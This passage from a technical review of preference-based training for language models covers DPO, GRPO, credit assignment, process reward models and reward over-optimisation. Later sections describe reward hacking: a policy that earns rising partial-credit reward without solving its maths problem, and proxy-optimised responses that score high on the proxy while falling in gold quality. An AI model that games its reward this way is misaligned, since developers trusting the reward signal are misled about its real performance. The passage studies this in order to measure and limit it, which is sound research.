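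Swamy and colleagues agree that regularisation contributes, but give further reasons to think it doesn't fully explain online training's advantage. SimPO, which has no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and online training also outperforms offline training on tasks where staying close to the reference matters little. They add that the two routes they compared used the same regulariser. This last point is the weakest, because the DPO loss constrains a policy mainly on the responses in its training pairs. If those pairs come from the policy itself, the same loss regularises it where it is most likely to go wrong.

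Whether a response counts as covered also depends on whether the model can generalize to it from the data. In a small simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 shared features and collected comparisons for only 50 of them. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, although it was not in the data. When they instead treated 500 responses as unrelated and covered half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data contained no information about which of those responses were good.

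### How fresh the text has to be

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, attributed the gap to when the training text was generated. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the initial comparisons in place of human judges. The policies and the preference model that labelled fresh responses each had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better than offline training, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

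They then saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. When the order was random, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but it came close to the online result on the fourth, from Chat Arena.

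The labels in the shuffled run came from the explicit preference model, but the policy usually still did worse, so having a separate reward model cannot explain the whole advantage. The policy lacked pairs that resembled the responses it was producing when it trained on them.

Higher-quality text did not make up for this. Tang and colleagues collected pairs from the finished online policy, whose responses were much better than the originals, and had the stand-in judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. Training on pairs close to the starting model's own responses helped more.

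Classification accuracy didn't explain the gap either. The offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50% but produced better responses. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on held-out comparisons could therefore pick the policy that produces worse responses.

Swamy and colleagues object that fresh responses contain no new information when a model fitted to the old comparisons labels them. But a training run takes a limited number of steps, and the same information may be more useful at one point than at another. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that fresh samples and contrastive losses such as DPO's work best together. They argued that online training helps particularly when the responses with the highest learned reward lie outside the original data.

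Whether a model learns more from its own outputs or from a fixed dataset also depends on the training method. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that an image generator learned more from DPO on its own images than from DPO on a fixed dataset. When trained simply to imitate the preferred images, it learned more from the fixed dataset, because imitation depends on how good the examples are and the dataset's images were generally better than the model's own. DPO depends instead on the difference between two examples.

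Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, later measured how often the training responses need refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model that writes the responses received the latest parameters. The reward came from checking the final answer for maths problems and from an existing reward model for chat.

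| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

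In this table, "offline" means that the starting model wrote all the responses before training, and the reward model or the answer check then labelled them. Swamy and colleagues call nearly the same procedure "online". Every row therefore used an explicit reward, and the improvement from offline to semi-online DPO measures the effect of refreshing the responses. On maths, refreshing them every 100 updates was enough to get the full benefit. On chat, 100 updates between refreshes was too long for stable training, because the model went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 updates.

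The table also shows the effect of the optimiser alone. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average, so it needs no critic. It matched online DPO on Math500 to within the standard error, did worse on AlpacaEval and did better on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried combining the two losses on maths and found no substantial difference. With an explicit reward and fresh text, switching between DPO's loss and a policy gradient affected results much less than switching between fresh and stale text.

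This evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly, and on maths the responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference policy stayed fixed. Updating the reference policy along with the model being trained reduced that risk, but the final model then no longer optimises the original trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model.

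Semi-online training also lets many machines generate and score responses in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for the next update. This saves the most time when models are large and responses are long.

### Weak reward models and weak policies

The early comparisons of PPO with offline DPO changed the reward, the text and the optimiser together, so they could not show which one mattered. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* treats several of them as evidence about reward model quality. It reports that PPO beat DPO when given a good reward model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and when given a perfect reward signal by Xu and colleagues (2024) in tests that included programming problems. In the original DPO paper, by contrast, DPO beat a version of PPO whose reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs.

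The same paper tests this reading in controlled experiments with GPT-2 Large. A model trained to recognise harmless text served as the true reward. The researchers weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer on human comparisons, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. They then compared two-stage RLHF with online DPO, running every experiment with three random seeds.

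| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Fully trainable | Two-stage RLHF gains a clear advantage when rewards are large |
| True reward | Half frozen | Two-stage RLHF wins |
| Weak | Fully trainable | Online DPO wins |
| Weak | Half frozen | Online DPO wins |

The directions of the differences agree with the theorems on misspecified models. In the first row, the difference increased when the researchers multiplied the reward by 4, as the theory predicts. The theorems do not determine the result in the last row, which the researchers attribute to a reward model that was weaker than the policy.

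However, the experiments vary the information each method receives as well as capacity. In the first two rows, reinforcement learning received exact scores from the true reward, while online DPO received only which of two responses was better. In the last two rows, online DPO still received comparisons based on the true reward, while reinforcement learning had to use a reward model that approximated it poorly. A developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons can't give either method the true reward, so the results are weak evidence about which would perform better in that case, though they do give the developer good reason to check the reward model before training against it.

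### A reward model without fresh text

A recent method keeps the reward model but does without new text. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), a reward model learns from the human comparisons and then estimates, for each pair in the same dataset, the probability that a judge would prefer the recorded winner. The policy trains with the DPO loss on a blend of this probability and the original verdict:

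$$\text{target}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the recorded winner a 70% chance of winning and α is 0.5. The target is then 85%, and the loss is lowest when the winner's implicit reward is 1.73 higher than the loser's. With α = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. The reward model's probabilities add an estimate of how often judges disagree, which single verdicts don't provide.

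Zhang and colleagues tested the method, which they call DP3O, on Pythia 2.8B, using a larger model in place of the judges. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 61.8% | – |
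| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

The researchers describe DP3O as performing comparably to iterative DPO, but in the table it appears to close about half the gap. Because DP3O improved without any newly generated text, this is the most direct evidence here that an explicit reward model helps by itself. New text and the choice of the best and worst responses in each round could explain the rest of the gap. Results were worse when the researchers took the probabilities from a DPO model's implicit reward instead, so softer labels alone do not explain the improvement.

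The paper also helps explain why the equivalence theorem fails in practice. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped preference labels and trained both kinds of model on them with the same underlying network. The DPO policy memorised the random labels completely, while the reward model did no better than chance. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of model can represent the same functions, but they did not behave as though they could. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy's output layer has a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, while a reward model's has a single set. The extra weights let a policy fit noise as well as preferences.

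DP3O again did better than DPO on chat benchmarks when tested on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Both models are larger than the Pythia models but far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the effect sizes may not carry over to them.

A reward model can also worsen results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment after flipping some of the labels in the human data.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
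|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

When the labels were nearly random, iterative DPO became worse with every round. It treats the reward model's choice of best and worst responses as certain, so the policy learns the reward model's mistakes, generates more of the text that the reward model overrates, and trains on that text in the next round. DP3O used the same kind of reward model, but the probabilities it uses stay near 50% when the reward model is uncertain, so training then changes the policy little.

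## One reward at the end against rewards along the way

In nearly all the language-model experiments so far, each response received a single score or verdict, however long it was. Reinforcement learning has to turn that score into a separate adjustment for every token. PPO does this with a learned prediction, while GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. Researchers have also tried giving rewards along the way, either by judging each step or by dividing the final score among the parts of a response.

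### From one score to many tokens

Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction, just before token t, of the reward still to come, and let r_t be the token's own reward, which is usually zero. With γ = 1, the surprise at token t is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The token's advantage is this surprise plus the later ones, which count for less the further away they are:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

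In the earlier example, "Paris" raised the predicted score from 0.6 to 1.4, so its surprise is about 0.8.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 0.95, at which a surprise 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its full weight. The final score therefore affects early tokens mainly through the critic's predictions, which the critic has to learn from final scores. Chen and colleagues argue that when these predictions are poor, the shared score dominates the advantages, and training pushes most tokens of a response in the same direction.

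A critic can be as large as the policy. GRPO avoids that cost by comparing each response's reward with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response i, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in response i gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the advantage by the response's length. If an automatic check passes one of four responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

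| Response | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.732 | 0.0173 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.0058 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.0029 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.0014 |

Training reinforces a false start in response 1 as much as the step that corrected it, and penalizes a correct opening in response 4 as much as the mistake that followed. If all four responses pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

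Like PPO, GRPO reuses each batch for several updates. It therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it, and clips this ratio to limit the change. The objective also includes the usual KL penalty.

### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) take the bandit view, arguing that training a language model with a single final reward keeps little of the sequential problem for which reinforcement learning was developed. The state is only a list of the actions so far, each transition is predictable, and every token gets an equal share of the reward. They then simplify the GRPO objective until it resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs.

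They begin by dropping the KL penalty, citing evidence that it matters little when clipping already limits each update. Next they assume that the probability ratios stay inside the clipping range, so clipping has no effect. Since the advantage is the same for every token in a response, they can move it outside the sum over tokens. With a pass-or-fail reward, all the correct responses to a prompt share one advantage and all the wrong ones share another. For a success rate p within the group, these are

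$$\hat A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The remaining objective raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues replace its two changing weights with constants and call the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

The last replacement does not follow from algebra. In the example above, GRPO gives the correct response a weight of 1.732 and the three wrong ones a combined weight of 1.732. Equal weights per response would give the wrong ones a combined weight three times that of the correct one. Dropping the KL penalty can also do harm. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports that removing it raised GRPO's error from 14.5% to 66.6% when small networks were trained to produce a seven-token sequence and rewarded only for a perfect result. The derivation therefore shows that the two methods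 are similar, but experiments are needed to find out whether the differences matter.

Samineni and colleagues compared them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. All methods sampled five responses per prompt from the current model. The table gives test accuracy for two sizes of Qwen-2.5, in billions of parameters.

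| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 78.2% | 37.7% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2% | 76.9% | 42.4% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 51.7% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong responses | 55.3% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on both | 55.7% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 65.9% |

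GSM8K shows little difference between the methods, since even training only against wrong responses works almost as well as GRPO. On Countdown, which is more informative, fine-tuning on both correct and wrong responses matched GRPO with the smaller model but scored 5.5 points lower with the larger one.

On GSM8K, the two methods scored about the same with DeepSeek-Math-7B (83.7% against 82.4%) and Qwen3-8B (91.5% against 92.1%). PPO scored 81.9% and 91.8%, so a critic that can credit individual tokens brought no benefit there. The scores were further apart when the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500. The fine-tuned model scored 49.4%, while GRPO scored 34.0%, below the starting model's 40.8%. The paper calls the fine-tuned model's result "slightly higher", but a 15-point gap is hard to explain if the two are versions of one method.

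### Why responses get longer

Models trained with GRPO often write longer and longer responses, which DeepSeek took as a sign that its R1 model was learning to reason. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the division by length. This division favours brevity among correct responses by giving shorter ones more credit per token, but it also gives longer wrong responses a smaller penalty per token. In the four-response example, the 400-token wrong response is penalised a quarter as much per token as the 100-token one.

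They tested this on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, correct responses lengthened only slightly, while wrong ones first shortened and then lengthened substantially. The same happened when they fine-tuned the model on both correct and wrong responses. When they fine-tuned it on correct responses alone, lengths stayed roughly constant.

Selection could explain part of the growth, because as a model improves, its remaining failures come from harder problems, which may prompt longer attempts. But selection should also have lengthened the failures of the model trained only on correct responses, so the evidence for the length bias is fairly good on this task. It is weaker for reasoning models that write many thousands of tokens, since these experiments capped responses at 1,024. The bias comes from dividing by response length, not from end-of-response rewards in general,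 and later variants such as Dr. GRPO leave out that division.

### What a policy gradient supplies

One can accept most of this algebra and still reject the suggestion in the title *RL in Name Only?* that the training isn't really reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning method samples new responses from the current model, raises the probability of those that pass and lowers the probability of those that fail. REINFORCE does the same for responses whose rewards are above or below a baseline. A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem with one step, and Ahmadian and colleagues used the bandit view to argue for simpler reinforcement learning.

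The differences from ordinary supervised fine-tuning also have measurable effects. On Countdown, adding the wrong responses raised the larger model's accuracy by 12 points but lowered the smaller model's by 6. The timing of the samples also mattered in the previous section's experiments on stale and fresh responses. Samineni and colleagues themselves say that the value of reinforcement learning here lies in exploring and filtering. Their more important claim, that GRPO does not determine which tokens deserve credit, is correct.

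Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the next state in a conversation depends on the user's reply, so the bandit view fails there and for agents that use tools. They add that a long conversation could involve more than 10,000 actions, while the best-known successes of earlier reinforcement learning involved 250 to 3,000.

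Suppose an agent's search finds the right page half the time. The agent then answers correctly 90% of the time if it has the page and 10% if it does not, so it starts with a 50% chance of success. In one run the search fails, but the agent works out the answer anyway. A perfect critic would give the search a credit of −0.4 and the later reasoning +0.9. GRPO gives both the same positive advantage.

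GRPO can still learn in this setting. The policy gradient remains valid because changing the policy's parameters does not change how the search engine works, and over many runs good searches succeed more often than bad ones. But the learner has to average out the randomness in the search results. The best next action also depends on what the search engine returned, so the problem is sequential and cannot be described as choosing one complete response in advance, even if the only reward comes at the end.

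### Labels for each step

One remedy for a sparse reward is to judge each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark the steps of machine-written maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used the resulting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities.

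When this process reward model picked the best of many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, it was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and maths exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. A large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans, and step labels again gave better results at every dataset size.

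This experiment tested how well solutions were judged, since Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found that step labels and final-answer labels led to similar final performance on grade-school maths.

Using step scores as rewards also gives the policy something new to exploit. If each correct step earned 0.1, a response could earn 2 by stating 20 true but useless facts. The product of step probabilities that Lightman and colleagues used avoids this problem, because an extra step can never raise it, but the probabilities are estimates, so the product can still reward a convincing mistake. Clay and colleagues describe the record of process reward models as mixed, citing, among other work, a 2026 analysis by Tiwari and colleagues of how easily such models can be hacked.

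### Dividing up an existing score

Step labels are expensive, so several methods derive token rewards from the comparisons that a developer already has.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO for this purpose. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization, trains a model with DPO, then trains a policy with PPO, using the DPO model's log ratio for each token as the reward. In the earlier example, ordinary PPO would give the two words of "Yes, certainly" rewards of 0 and 2, while an ideal DPO model would give them 0.496 and 0.477. The method beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

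The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward density, because the token rewards and PPO's final score come from different learned models. In theory, if the PPO stage uses only the DPO rewards and a KL penalty of the same weight β, the best policy is the DPO model. The PPO stage can have a different optimum only if the penalty has a different weight or another reward is added.

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. They cut a response into tokens, phrases or sentences and have the reward model score versions with some of the pieces blanked out. Each piece receives the average change in the score when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Exact calculation takes 2ᴺ evaluations for N pieces, so they use an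 approximation whose computation grows with N².

They tested it with PPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the reward model's average score on test prompts over five runs.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Score spread evenly over tokens | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

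The middle column is a control. Spreading the score evenly makes the reward just as dense but carries no information about which tokens mattered. This helped a little on two tasks and hurt on dialogue, so assigning credit to the right tokens matters more than making the reward dense. The scores come from the reward model used to train the policies. When other language models acted as judges, the Shapley version's advantage over ordinary RLHF was more modest. They preferred it in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on dialogue.

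Cao and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. The shares add up to the original score, so every complete response keeps its return. But an earlier piece's share depends on what the model writes later, and PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on. Suppose two sentences would each score 2 alone but only 1 together because they repeat each other. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.5. The second sentence therefore gets a positive reward in PPO even though it lowered the total from 2 to 1. The method also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text, so a check on the final answer can't serve as the reward.

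Chen and colleagues argue that tokens are too fine a unit, because people judge claims and sentences. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It swaps each sentence for alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses a bargaining formula to set the shares. A small network then weights the tokens within each sentence. All the weights are positive, so the method can change how much each part of a response counts, but it cannot penalize a bad sentence in a response with a positive advantage.

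They trained Gemma-2-9B on dialogue data. A separate reward model scored the result above ordinary RLHF in 51.1% of comparisons and below it in 39.5%. The result nearly tied with the Shapley method, at 45.8% to 44.1%, but did worse than it on a set of adversarial prompts. A simpler version that gave every sentence an equal share won 51.4% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, and the full bargaining formula won 53.3% in the same test, so the elaborate first stage added little.

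The case for dividing the score by sentence rests more on stability. In a run with about three times the usual learning rate, the training reward under the Shapley method fell below zero and mostly stayed there. A method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights failed in the same way, while the sentence-based method remained stable. Chen and colleagues explain that dividing a reward model's noisy score very finely can concentrate the noise on a few tokens. However, this was a single illustrative run. In the ordinary runs, the PPO objective fluctuated less with sentence-based credit, but the policy moved further from the reference than under plain RLHF.

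The extra evaluation slows training. A training step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary RLHF, 21.2 with the sentence-based method and 27.0 with Shapley values.

Another method needs much less computation and works within direct preference training. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training, which puts more weight on openings. The original preference usually still held after the cut, because differences in quality appeared early. With DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral model. But it lowered the score on Arena-Hard from 36.3% to 29.1% for a Llama 3 model already tuned to follow instructions.

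### Credit for partial success

Dividing a score does not help when the score is always zero. Clay and colleagues studied this problem by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding them only if the exact words appeared.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
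| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern is consistent with GRPO's formula. In a group of eight responses, at least one succeeds about 25% of the time if the success rate is 3.5%, but only 4% of the time if it is 0.5%. When the researchers rewarded closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character edits needed, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. This reward still came only once, at the end, but it helped because it distinguished near misses from complete failures. However, a model that had already learned the quotation did worse with it than with the pass-or-fail reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact words.

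They then used one problem from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. A language model acted as the process reward model and gave partial credit for each of five parts of the known solution, with later parts worth much more. The researchers also made two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained towards the correct answer and one trained away from it.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
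|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Partial credit greatly helped the unaltered model, and some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, if the reward is dense and accurate enough. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the model was trained and tested on the same problem, and its reward was built from that problem's solution, which a developer would not have for an unsolved problem. A starting rate of 3.9% is also not negligible. Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly from a slightly lower rate, so something besides the rarity of success must have slowed learning on the maths problem.

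The last row shows that step rewards can mislead a developer who watches only the reward. Under partial credit, the average reward of the model trained away from the answer rose steadily to about 0.6, but the model never solved the problem.

Kaddour asked whether the update rule is part of what makes sparse rewards difficult. In Target Policy Optimization (TPO), the trainer computes a target probability for each sampled response and then fits the policy to those targets. The targets follow the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective, applied only to the sampled responses. If the four responses in the GRPO example start equally probable, the target is 77% for the correct one and 7.7% for each of the others. The update stops once the policy reaches these proportions, whereas GRPO's advantages would keep raising the correct response's probability.

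Small networks learned to produce sequences of 7 to 10 tokens, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. The table gives the share of sequences with any mistake after training.

| Sequence length | GRPO | PPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 26.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 90.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% | 7.4% |

PPO had only one response per prompt here, while the other methods had eight, but it still failed at length 10 when Kaddour equalised the total number of responses. With a reward for every correct token, versions of all three methods got below 1% wrong tokens on sequences of 10. Dense rewards were not always enough for GRPO and PPO, however. When the reward counted correct tokens only up to the first mistake, TPO was the only method to get below 1% on any of the four tasks, and it did so on all of them.

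TPO's advantage partly carried over to language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO and TPO finished with similar scores on GSM8K, about 85% to 87%. On graph-colouring puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B scored close to zero throughout 300 steps of GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO, although both methods used the same pass-or-fail reward.

### When denser rewards helped

Rewards along the way helped most when the starting model rarely succeeded and the added rewards contained new information about the task, such as which parts of a solution were right. They made little difference when models already succeeded often, as on GSM8K. Methods that only divide an existing score add no new judgements, and they produced smaller gains over ordinary RLHF. Those gains also depended on how the score was divided, as the results with the evenly spread reward showed.

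TPO's results fit Jia and colleagues' theoretical argument that when step-by-step supervision works better, the cause may be weak algorithms more than missing information in the final reward. A developer whose model sometimes succeeds could therefore try a better update rule, or more samples per prompt, before paying for step labels. If the model never succeeds, neither will help, and the developer needs easier problems, example solutions or credit for partial progress. The developer then has to check partial credit against the final outcome, because a policy can earn it without finishing the task.

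## Experiments on over-optimising a learned preference signal

A reward fitted to comparisons is an estimate, and training against it steers the policy towards responses with the highest estimated reward. Some of these responses are good, but others score well only because the estimate is too high. With enough training, the learned score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The policy that earned partial credit without solving its maths problem was a small example.

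### A gold model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation takes many judgements at every stage of training, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

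They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores are

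$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between methods, and this β is not the KL penalty weight. The invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5 illustrate the reinforcement learning curve.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
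| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls below the starting policy's score at about 55. For any values of the constants, this curve returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak, and the best-of-n curve does so at 4 times the KL divergence at its own peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

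Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in the proxy score is a real improvement, however strong the optimisation, so quality still rises, though by less than the score suggests.

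In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, made training settle sooner but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

### How far a given amount of data supports optimisation

The 2022 experiments found no simple rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

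$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log n). The formula suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

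They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Collecting far more comparisons should therefore bring modest gains.

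The KL rule is harder to apply. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training any policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used creative writing to test whether choosing the reward model that agrees best with held-out judgements avoids over-optimisation. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It labelled pairs of stories for smaller language-model judges, which then chose between a policy's fresh responses in online DPO. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their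 reasoning first.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. It was then rated below a policy trained by a reasoning judge that had received no special training (542). That untrained judge had agreed with the gold model only 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the trained one.

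Fresh responses therefore do not prevent over-optimisation if the judge stays fixed. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain. They differed in training method as well as format, and the gold model was a verdict-only judge trained in the same way as the judges that did better, so it may make the same mistakes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Judges larger than the policy also gave better results, whereas Swamy and colleagues saw no benefit from them on summaries.

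### Direct methods have the same peak

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results can deteriorate in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They tested seven values of the KL penalty and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

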